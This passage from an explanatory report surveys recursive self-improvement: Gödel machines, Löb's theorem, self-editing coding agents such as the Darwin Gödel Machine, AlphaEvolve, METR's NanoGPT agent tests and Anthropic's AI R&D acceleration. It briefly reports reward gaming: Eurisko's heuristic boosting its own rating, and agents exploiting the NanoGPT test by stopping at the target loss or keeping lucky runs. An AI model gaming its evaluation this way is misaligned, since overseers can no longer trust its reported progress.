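The machine accepts a rewrite only if it can prove that waiting isn't worthwhile, because further searching might find a better one. As *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes, a rewrite may also replace the proof searcher. The same test therefore applies both to changes in the task program and to changes in how the machine searches for rewrites.

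Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite a Gödel machine accepts is the best available choice, given its axioms. His theorem doesn't establish how many useful rewrites exist or how long it takes to find the proofs, and it would hold even if the machine ran forever without changing a line of code.

Nobody knows how to prove that a change to a modern AI system will improve it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent, a program that lets a language model write and run code by itself. Even a tool for running tests, which seems like an obvious improvement, might confuse the model, depending on how developers trained it and what else it is using. No theory predicts this from the model's weights, so the only way to find out is to try the tool.

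*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves that no procedure can decide in every case whether a rewrite is an improvement. A machine could still prove that many individual rewrites are improvements, such as replacing a slow sorting method with a faster one that gives the same output.

### Trusting a successor with Löb's theorem

Even a machine with perfect axioms has trouble approving a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. Suppose the machine uses a system of logic, T, and takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. Now suppose it could build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it tries to prove in general that any action T proves safe really is safe.

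The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that this is impossible for any consistent system of the usual kind. His theorem says that, for any statement P:

if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P

If a program's logic could prove that its own safety proofs are reliable for every action, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. A program with a consistent logic therefore can't prove that the safety proofs of a successor using the same logic are reliable for every action.

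The program can approve a successor that uses a weaker logical system, but that successor can only approve one that uses a still weaker system, so the logic weakens with each generation. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper. Researchers have since found partial ways around it. For example, the "logical inductor" that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described in 2016 assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and, on average, learns to trust its own later estimates.

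Löb's theorem is a problem for anyone who wants a guarantee that a long chain of successors will stay safe. It matters much less for whether self-improvement slows down, because AI companies test new models instead of trying to prove anything about them. The theorem doesn't prevent testing, although tests can't give the certainty that Schmidhuber wanted.

### Whether a closed program can add information to itself

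Matt Mahoney, who works on data compression, and Yampolskiy have used algorithmic information theory to argue that a program without outside input can't improve itself much. In this theory, the complexity K of a file is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Suppose a program P₁ rewrites itself as P₂, then as P₃, and so on, without any outside data or random numbers. Anyone who has P₁ and the number n can recreate Pₙ by running the process until the nth version appears. It follows that:

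K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + a small overhead

Writing down the number one million takes only about 20 bits, so the millionth version contains at most about 20 bits more information than the first, apart from the overhead.

The inequality is correct, but it limits the length of a program's shortest description, which has very little to do with the program's ability. AlphaGo Zero needed only the rules of Go, which fit on a page, to become superhuman. Its trained weights fill a large file, but that file has a short description: the rules, the training program, the starting number for the random-number generator, and the number of steps to run. By Mahoney's measure, the program gained almost no information as it went from playing very badly to playing better than any human.

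Its gains came from computation. Sunehag gives the related example of chess endgames. The rules already determine whether each position with a few pieces left is won, lost or drawn, but working this out for all of them takes an enormous amount of computation. A program that has saved the results can look up the answer almost instantly.

His framework also includes a simple search problem that shows how much saved results can help. A program must find the one correct string of 40 binary digits by testing candidates. If it knows none of the digits, it may need about a trillion tests. If it has already worked out and saved the first 20, it needs at most about a million. The saved digits follow from the problem, so they add no information in Mahoney's sense, but they make the rest of the search about a million times shorter.

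*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* points out that one fixed program can simulate an agent's whole history of edits to its own code, if both have access to the same resources. Self-editing therefore doesn't make any problem solvable that was unsolvable in principle before, though it may lead to a solution much sooner.

The information argument is stronger when the answers don't follow from anything the program already has, as with the effects of a new drug. Language models that train on their own unchecked writing also have trouble. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite research on "model collapse", in which successive models, each trained on its predecessor's output, gradually lose the variety of the original human data. Even a very small share of such output can cause this. But AI companies run tests and collect new data, so their models don't improve in a closed system.

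### Eurisko and the Self-Taught Optimizer

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, from the late 1970s and early 1980s, was the first well-known program that could improve its own methods of improvement. It used rules of thumb called heuristics, such as looking at extreme cases. Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same format as the concepts they worked on, so one heuristic could modify another.

Lenat used Eurisko to design fleets for a tournament of the science-fiction wargame *Traveller*. Its fleets won in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat regularly went through the program's ideas and removed the bad ones, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory.

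Eurisko later stopped producing useful ideas. One weakness was its scoring, since a heuristic got a high rating by adding its own name to the list of heuristics that had made valuable discoveries. In a 1984 paper on Eurisko and its predecessor, Lenat and John Seely Brown identified a deeper problem. A small change to a short rule often produces another meaningful rule, but most small changes to a long one produce nonsense. As the rules became more complicated, good changes became harder to find by trial and error. Lenat concluded that the program needed far more general knowledge, and he spent the following decades on a project to enter it by hand.

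Language models have much of that knowledge, so they can suggest changes that make sense even in long programs. In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues tested this with the Self-Taught Optimizer. They wrote a short "improver", a program that prompts a language model for better versions of another program and keeps the highest-scoring one. They then gave the improver its own code to improve, and scored each new version by how well it improved programs for other tasks.

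With GPT-4, the improver got better over a few rounds, mainly by adopting established search methods such as genetic algorithms, which combine and vary the best solutions found so far. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the improver got worse on average. It could rewrite all its own code, but the language model stayed fixed, and whether the loop worked depended on that model. The team said this wasn't full recursive self-improvement.

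### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. They started with a coding agent that had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The agent could rewrite all its code, including its tools, instructions and the steps it followed, but it could not change the weights of its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

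In each round, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. OpenAI's o1 model read the log of a task that the parent had failed and suggested one improvement. The parent then made the change to its own code, which produced a child agent. The system tested the child on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

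The system was more likely to choose parents with high scores and few children. Under its formula, an agent that scored 50% and had three working children was about as likely to become a parent again as a childless agent that scored 30%. Keeping weaker agents was useful because some of them had changes that helped only after further edits. Twice in the line that led to the best agent, a child scored lower than its parent, but one of its descendants later beat every earlier agent.

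After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark with exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. For example, the agents had learned to replace part of a file without overwriting the rest, and to make several attempts and choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed. The Polyglot scores in the table come from a smaller sample, on which the full system scored 38%.

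| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample | New agents that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, so only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not given |

When the original agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose from 20% to 39%, so nearly two-thirds of the improvement didn't require agents to get better at editing. When agents edited themselves without the archive, they hardly improved. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains seem to come at least as much from a good search method as from self-improvement.

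One SWE-bench run of the full system took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs without self-improving agents or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. The score rose by about 1.4 percentage points per $1,000 in the full system and by 1.9 points in the run without self-improving agents, where the original agent made every edit. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the full system, because later points are harder to gain. Progress with the original agent tapered off quickly, so spending another $12,000 on that version might have achieved very little.

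Switching to a better language model could help an agent more than all 80 rounds of editing. In the Polyglot run, o3-mini did the test exercises, and the best agent reached 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored 32.0% when Zhang and colleagues ran it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. The best agent raised Claude's score only to 33.3%, so many of its changes probably made up for weaknesses specific to o3-mini. The improvements from the SWE-bench run transferred much better. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the original agent scored 19.0% and the best agent scored 59.5%.

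The agents couldn't change the tests, the archive rules, the way the system chose parents or the instructions for suggesting improvements. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the system so that agents can also edit how they come up with improvements. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine and other successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that scores higher on programming tasks is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this is often wrong. In the Darwin machine and a similar system, SICA, the scores used to choose parents had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with how well later generations did.

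Wang and colleagues therefore judged each agent together with all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. Suppose agent X passes 28 of 60 tests and its descendants pass 40 of 120. Agent Y passes 20 of 60, and its descendants pass 70 of 120. X scores higher on its own, but its clade's success rate is 38%, compared with 50% for Y's, so their system would usually choose Y as the next parent. This measure correlated with long-term improvement at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

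They also proved that a system with perfect knowledge of each clade's potential could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that finding proofs uses no resources and that the system can repeat tests under the same conditions, so it applies to a very idealised version of Schmidhuber's machine. A real system must estimate a clade's potential from a limited number of tests.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports a test on 60 SWE-bench tasks with GPT-5 mini as the fixed language model. The new method's best agent solved 56.7% of the tasks, while the two older methods reached 50% and 53.3%, so the new method was ahead by only two to four tasks. Its advantage in processor time is more convincing, since one older method used 2.38 times as much.

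Scores for other systems vary widely. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* lists an improvement from 17% to 53% for SICA, which edits all of its own Python code, and a score of 78.3% on the same 60 tasks for a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues. But these systems used different language models, so we can't tell whether newer self-editing methods work better or the models were better at programming. Memorised SWE-bench material may also have raised the scores.

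A few newer systems make more of the process editable. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves both the coding agent and a reviewer that gives feedback on its work. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), however, the reviewer only adds to the evidence before the full Polyglot test, which is still outside the agents' control.

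### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Most of these systems improve the software around a fixed model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has also helped with training the models it depends on. A person gives it a starting program, marks the parts it may change and writes a second program that scores the results. Google's Gemini models then suggest changes, and AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of good programs to develop further. The scoring program and the Gemini models' weights stay fixed during this process.

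AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications, including when the numbers are complex. The previous record for complex numbers was 49, from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. Matrix multiplication is the main operation in training neural networks, and DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up one of the low-level programs that multiply matrices for Gemini. That program became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

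This is a real feedback loop, because Gemini helped speed up its own training, but the effect was small. A program that is 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so if this saved 1% of the total, the program probably accounted for only about 5% of training time. Even reducing its running time to zero couldn't save much more than that. To halve the training time, AlphaEvolve would have to find about 69 separate savings of 1% across many parts of the process. DeepMind described the gains as moderate in its report and said that each turn of the loop took months.

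The 1% is a single result, so it can't show whether later savings were easier or harder to find.

### Models that change their own weights

Some systems do change the model's weights over several rounds. In a 2024 Meta experiment called Self-Rewarding Language Models, a Llama 2 model wrote several answers to each question, graded them itself, and was then trained to prefer its best answers to its worst. Another language model judged the answers of three successive versions against GPT-4 Turbo's, and Llama's share of wins rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. The gains hadn't clearly slowed, but two rounds are too few to establish a trend.

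In R-Zero, a 2025 system, one copy of a model invents mathematics problems and another copy tries to solve them. Nobody supplies the correct answers, so the system treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Over three rounds the problems got harder and the accuracy of these answers fell from about 79% to 63%, so the solver was training on a larger share of wrong answers.

Models have similar trouble when they revise their work without outside feedback. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, stops producing better answers after a few rounds. They also cite an experiment in which models without outside feedback often made their answers worse.

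These results fit a broader pattern described by Chen and colleagues, who rank the signals used to measure whether a system has improved, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's evaluation of its own work at the bottom. They conclude that self-improvement has generally worked better with higher-ranked signals. AlphaGo Zero could keep improving for weeks because the rules of Go always determined the winner, while R-Zero had only a majority vote among its own answers.

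Nearly all the papers Chen and colleagues surveyed measure improvement against a fixed, outside test. Very few let a system change its own definition of "better" without human review. This restriction is sensible, because a system that can change the test can raise its score without getting better at anything, much as Eurisko's heuristic did. But it also means hardly any published experiments test the open-ended self-improvement that Good's argument requires. AI companies may have gone further internally, but the survey covers only published work.

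### Whether each gain makes the next one cheaper

Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement is that each system in a series must help make a successor that can achieve a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same amount. A rising score isn't enough to show that a system is getting better at improving itself, because a team of human programmers with fixed abilities can also raise a score by adding one useful feature after another.

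If one agent needs 20 attempts to get from 20% to 50%, and its successor needs only five to get from 45% to 50%, the successor may have had less left to do. To make improvements comparable, Sunehag measures each one relative to the system that made it, rather than by the work needed to reach a fixed score.

The criterion is closely related to the return to research, r. If a comparable improvement means another doubling of algorithmic efficiency, and work means computing time on a fixed stock of chips, then software in the fully automated Jones model meets the criterion exactly when r is above 1. A loop that fizzles out fails the criterion, even if the software improves a lot.

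Sunehag demonstrates the criterion with a program that searches an unsorted catalogue. As it searches, it sorts the entries into groups and keeps the groups, so each round takes less work than the one before. If he undoes the first sorting step of a round, the next round no longer takes less work, which confirms that the program's own earlier sorting caused the reduction. But this is a toy example, and the reduction comes from an index that any programmer could have written.

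The published results for coding agents don't settle whether they meet the criterion. The best evidence that they do is that 51% of the agents in the full Darwin system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every edit, so the full system needed on average about two attempts to produce a working agent instead of three. Yet the rate was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, where agents did edit themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that the higher-scoring agents cost more to run, so fewer attempts didn't necessarily mean less work. The weak correlations that Wang and colleagues found suggest that an agent can become a better programmer without becoming much better at improving itself.

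Sunehag also recommends counting human work separately from machine work. A coding agent might cut the time researchers spend on each improvement while total computation rises. If researchers' time is the bottleneck, progress would speed up even as the machines became less efficient at finding improvements.

A direct test of the criterion on coding agents wouldn't be very expensive. Researchers could take five agents from different stages of the line that led to the best one, give each 20 attempts to improve itself on the same budget, and compare the gains. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, so testing the 100 new agents would cost about $35,000, plus the cost of making the edits.

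## What AI agents now add to AI research

Most self-editing agents get better at programming exercises, which are only loosely related to AI research. METR has tested agents on a current AI research problem, and AI companies publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. The most direct test of diminishing returns is to keep spending money on an agent working on one problem and compare its gains with what people would achieve on the same budget.

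### What a one per cent speedup costs people

METR (2026) ran such a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants all use a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, and their models must reach the same loss on unseen web text. They can change almost everything else about the training method. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half, in 82 steps. The contest's training runs are tiny compared with commercial ones, but some of its results carry over. For example, several developers of large models have adopted the Muon rule for adjusting weights, which came out of the contest.

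To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors about six of their records. These took 142 hours and produced a combined 9.8% speedup, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind every record from the code and related discussion. After METR scaled these estimates up to match the interviews, they came to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% speedup costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

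The effort needed for each percentage gain barely changed while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation, constant effort per percentage gain means β is about 0, compared with 0.48 in the chess estimate. Improvements therefore didn't seem to get harder to find over this range. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the evidence is weak. For example, Claude estimated only about seven hours for one record that had taken its author 40. The contributors also said that the remaining ideas were getting scarcer, but that their own tools and intuition had improved enough to make up for it. The effort figures may therefore understate how much harder improvements became to find.

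Gains in the contest's first months cost much less, about $200 per 1%, because contributors could import techniques that others had already researched. METR's figure excludes that earlier research and a lot of the contributors' own thinking. One of the two contributors estimated that he spent about 500 hours on background thinking and discussions over 18 records, or about 28 hours per record. The six records in the interviews took an average of 24 hours each, so including the background time could roughly double the cost.

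### What agents achieve with $10,000

METR then gave six AI models one run each, with a budget of up to $10,000 over five days. Each agent started from a record set in March 2026 and had 32 chips for its experiments. METR compared each agent's gains with the cost of getting the same gains from people to work out the model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and human experts would make equal progress. The agent is better value only below that budget.

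GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, had a horizon of zero. Their logs showed progress, but the gains disappeared when METR timed their final programs again. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries many variants and keeps the fastest will keep some that were just lucky. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. At METR's assumed wage, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 managed about 1%.

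The newer models made their first gains cheaply, then gained roughly the same amount each time spending doubled. If each doubling adds 0.3%, going from $500 to $1,000 buys that gain for $500, but going from $4,000 to $8,000 buys the same gain for $4,000. People would charge about $750 for it at either point.

Only part of the confirmed speedup was useful. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas from the two best models good enough to accept, but these ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Opus 4.8's usable gain was therefore about 0.9%, which people would have delivered for about $2,250. The maintainer particularly liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found by studying its own training logs. Other changes only exploited the test, for example by stopping the training as soon as the loss reached the target. The maintainer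 described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it less useful for other models.

Each model was run only once, so luck could account for some of the differences. The horizons also depend heavily on what human work costs. If people could deliver 1% for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120. If they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400, beyond the range METR tested.

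Some features of the test made the agents look worse than they are. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, probably because the agents had so many chips that they ran more experiments than they needed. METR expects a better setup to lower the cost but not to raise the maximum speedup by much. The starting program also contained some improvements that AI had already made, so fewer easy ones remained.

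Other features of the test could make agents look better than they are. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train their models on this contest. When METR started agents from a November 2024 record, the agents used improvements from later records, apparently recalled from their training data. The models showed no sign of recalling records set after March 2026, so recall shouldn't have affected the main results.

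### Why agents run out of improvements

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a simple explanation for why agents start fast and then level off. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. People pick more slowly but can reach the whole tree. With the symbols changed to avoid confusion with Jones's equation, the share of improvements that nobody has found yet is:

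remaining = h e^(−px − qy) + (1−h) e^(−px)

Here x is spending on people, y is spending on agents, and p and q measure how quickly people and agents find improvements. The share of improvements within the agents' reach is h. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so no amount of it helps find improvements outside the agents' reach.

Suppose a program has 100 possible improvements, and an agent can find 30 of them. For every $1,000 spent, the agent finds half of the remaining improvements it can find, while people find 5% of all those that remain.

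| Money spent | Found by the agent alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 15 | 5 |
| $2,000 | 22.5 | 9.8 |
| $4,000 | 28.1 | 18.5 |
| $7,000 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| $20,000 | 30 | 64.2 |

The expenditure horizon is just under $7,000, but a company with these costs should switch to people after spending about $2,400, when another dollar would yield as much if spent on people as on the agent. The agent's first run did better than people would have, but a second run would find almost nothing, so, as Cunningham and Shetty point out, running an agent twice doesn't provide two weeks of labour.

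Models based on Jones's equation describe the state of a technology with a single number, so a program that people have made 20% more efficient is equivalent to one that agents have made 20% more efficient. In the apple-picking model, by contrast, agents can still improve the first program a lot but have little left to find in the second.

The agent moves the program forward once but doesn't make later progress any faster. When it has finished, people still find 5% of the remaining improvements for every $1,000, as they did before. Each new model that can find harder improvements produces another jump. If companies release new models often enough, the jumps could look like a smooth acceleration, but the acceleration would depend on a supply of increasingly capable models.

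Self-improvement could provide that supply, because finding improvements to AI makes the next agent more capable. Cunningham and Shetty show that this process sustains itself only if useful improvements are dense enough just above the current agent's reach. Suppose a one-unit rise in an agent's reach lets it find improvements that raise the next agent's reach by 0.8 units. If that ratio stays constant, the following gain is 0.64 units, and the total gain approaches five units. If the ratio is 1.2 instead, each gain is larger than the last. Nobody has measured this density, which may also vary a lot between levels of capability.

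The model makes some strong simplifications. It assumes that finding one improvement never makes another possible, but a new network design, for example, usually creates many new settings for an agent to tune. It also leaves out people working with AI assistance.

### Speedups depend on what people have already tried

If agents mostly find easy improvements, they should do best on programs that people haven't worked on much. The published results fit this prediction quite well, although they come from different models with different budgets.

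Anthropic's training-code task is at one extreme, with the average speedup rising from about 3-fold to 52-fold in under a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and cautions against reading it as a real-world training speedup. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code.

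In AlgoTune, a benchmark for speeding up numerical programs, an agent made one program 142 times as fast by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard mathematics library, a change any experienced programmer could have made.

In his "autoresearch" runs in March 2026, Andrej Karpathy let an agent edit the training program of nanochat, his small language-model project, and test each change in about five minutes on one chip. Over two days it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that together cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. Karpathy wrote that he hadn't found these improvements himself, but he didn't consider them ground-breaking research. Many only adjusted constants, and some changed the random seed, the arbitrary starting number for the program's random choices. Changing the seed can improve a single run without improving the training method.

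At the other extreme, gains were 1–1.5% on the NanoGPT speedrun, where dozens of people had competed for two years and had already found most of the easy improvements.

Agents can also improve programs that people have already worked hard to optimize. Cunningham and Shetty describe a system called TTT-Discover, whose version of a low-level program used in the protein-folding model AlphaFold beat the best human versions by more than 15%. The experts who had set the task thought the system's strategy was similar to that of the best humans, "but executed better".

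### Whether newer models reach higher

In the apple-picking model, a newer agent could find the same improvements as its predecessor for less money, or it could find some that its predecessor never would. The first kind of progress saves a company money but runs out at the same point, so only the second can keep a feedback loop going.

METR (2026), in a separate note on metrics, distinguishes the cost of reaching a fixed score from the score a model reaches with a large budget. On the NanoGPT problem, newer models reached higher scores, though the evidence is one run each. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 levelled off with no real speedup, while the newer models kept improving after spending thousands of dollars. If newer models were only cheaper, each would follow the same curve as the last with every cost divided by some number, which is not what these results look like.

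The same pattern appears in a METR chart, discussed by Ord, of how long a task various agents can complete as they spend more on computation. The cost of having a person do a task rises roughly in proportion to its length, but for each agent, more spending eventually adds little to the length of task it can complete. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks as long as their time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost. This percentage hasn't risen as models have learned to complete longer tasks. Agents therefore seem to be limited more by the length of task they can complete than by their cost, at least for tasks that don't need expensive experiments.

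Nobody knows how much AI agents will eventually add to AI research. Of the first 77 NanoGPT speed records, four are labeled as having had help from AI systems. Cunningham and Shetty give two examples, which sped up training by about 1.2% and 0.9% using standard programming techniques. Muon, an optimizer invented by people, cut training time by 21%. A model that finds more small improvements than its predecessor isn't necessarily close to inventing something like Muon.

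An experiment at Anthropic gave agents more freedom to work on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they narrowed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of commercial size, so some of the 97% may reflect the test setup.

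Anthropic has also tried to measure whether its models have good judgement about what to do next. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, and showed models only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each model's suggested next step with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

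In each of these moments, the human had chosen badly. In a second set of 127 moments where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Models can therefore help researchers avoid some mistakes, but the experiment is no evidence that the models have better judgement overall.

### Code written, tasks finished and progress made

Companies usually report how much work AI does, which is easier to measure than how much progress it causes. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. The typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

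Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When code takes less work to write, people write code that wasn't worth writing before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that nearly eliminated one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But presumably no company would have paid for four years of that work, so the fixes were worth much less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's time.

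Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Engineers wouldn't produce so much extra code if it were nearly worthless, even if it is worth less than the code they would have written anyway.

Finished tasks are a better measure than lines of code, but people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on real tasks done by 16 experienced open-source programmers who knew their projects well. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards thought it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. A summary of a talk at the AI Engineer Code 2025 conference suggests that learning a tool can slow people down before it saves them any time. The programmers used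 tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than those of 2026, so the trial is weak evidence about current productivity, but it is a good reason to distrust self-reports.

More recent self-reports are much higher. One of METR's own self-reported estimates is about twofold. In March 2026, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. By October, users of its best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

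Even an accurate figure of this kind wouldn't measure how much faster the research goes. If AI makes tasks that fill 60% of a researcher's week 12 times as fast and doesn't speed up the other 40%, the week's work still takes 45% as long as before, so the researcher is about 2.2 times as fast. At Anthropic, engineers now have trouble reviewing code as quickly as Claude writes it, and employees have many more ideas than the company can pursue.

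Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI carries out. The company rates its work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached this level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or higher, where AI at least collaborates on large parts of a task, and none was at level 5.

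The way researchers work has changed very fast, and Claude leads a quarter of the work. But that share measures how much researchers delegate, and they will naturally start with the tasks that AI does best. Claude's quarter could contribute much less than a quarter of the progress, especially if the remaining work includes choosing which projects to pursue. It could also contribute more, if it frees the best researchers to spend their time on those choices.

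### Whether progress has become faster

Progress can be measured by how quickly new models become more capable. By this standard, observers in the first half of 2026 mostly saw modest effects from AI. In the spring, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. In August, Anthropic said in a Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company didn't yet believe that the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

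An outside review in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found a larger effect. METR's researchers spent about eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate of improvement had risen 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration.

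Other estimates had already been rising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists a speedup of at least 1.5-fold from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and one of about 1.7-fold from its documentation for a later Haiku model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute wasn't growing faster than before, which rules out the most obvious alternative cause. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace without this extra help would have been about 1.2. METR considered the employees' 12-fold estimates very weak evidence because they came from quick, informal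 polls and individual productivity isn't the same as the company's pace.

METR also gives reasons the doubling may be an overestimate. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A benchmark index can also rise faster simply because developers focus more on the skills it measures.

The doubling is compatible with the small gains on NanoGPT. METR's test in July used agents that worked alone, while Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. Anthropic's staff also had more capable models than METR tested. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and each may have found improvements that the previous one couldn't. In the apple-picking model, jumps this close together would look like a steady increase in the pace, but the increase would last only as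 long as each new AI model could find enough new improvements.

METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the review.

Outsiders can't check the conclusion either, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but thought it hard to say by how much. He argued that publishing the exact causes could show competitors how to speed up too.

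## How short the cycle can get and how high the ceiling is

METR found no serious bottleneck at Anthropic, but it looked only 12 months ahead. Over a longer period, even a loop with good returns to research is limited by the time each round of improvement takes and by how good software can get on a given stock of chips.

### Fitting infinitely many rounds into a finite time

AI improves in rounds, each lasting one generation time, but in the growth equation each small gain in efficiency immediately helps to find the next one. In August 2026, Ord worked out how improving in rounds changes the mathematics.

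Suppose each round takes a year, and each system's capability is the square of its predecessor's. Starting from 2, capability rises to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 over four years. It eventually overtakes any exponential curve, but it never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of rounds have finished by any given date and each adds a finite amount.

Suppose each round adds only one unit of capability but takes half as long as the round before, like the doublings in Solomonoff's toy model. If the first round takes a year, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and capability passes every finite level within that time.

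Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a definite date if, and only if, the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. The shrinking gains in the objection to Good's argument (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) fail the second condition, because their total never exceeds one even over infinitely many rounds. Gains of a half, a third, a quarter and so on meet it, because their total eventually passes any number.

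The rounds also have to shrink quickly, not just towards zero, as this table shows for a first round of one year.

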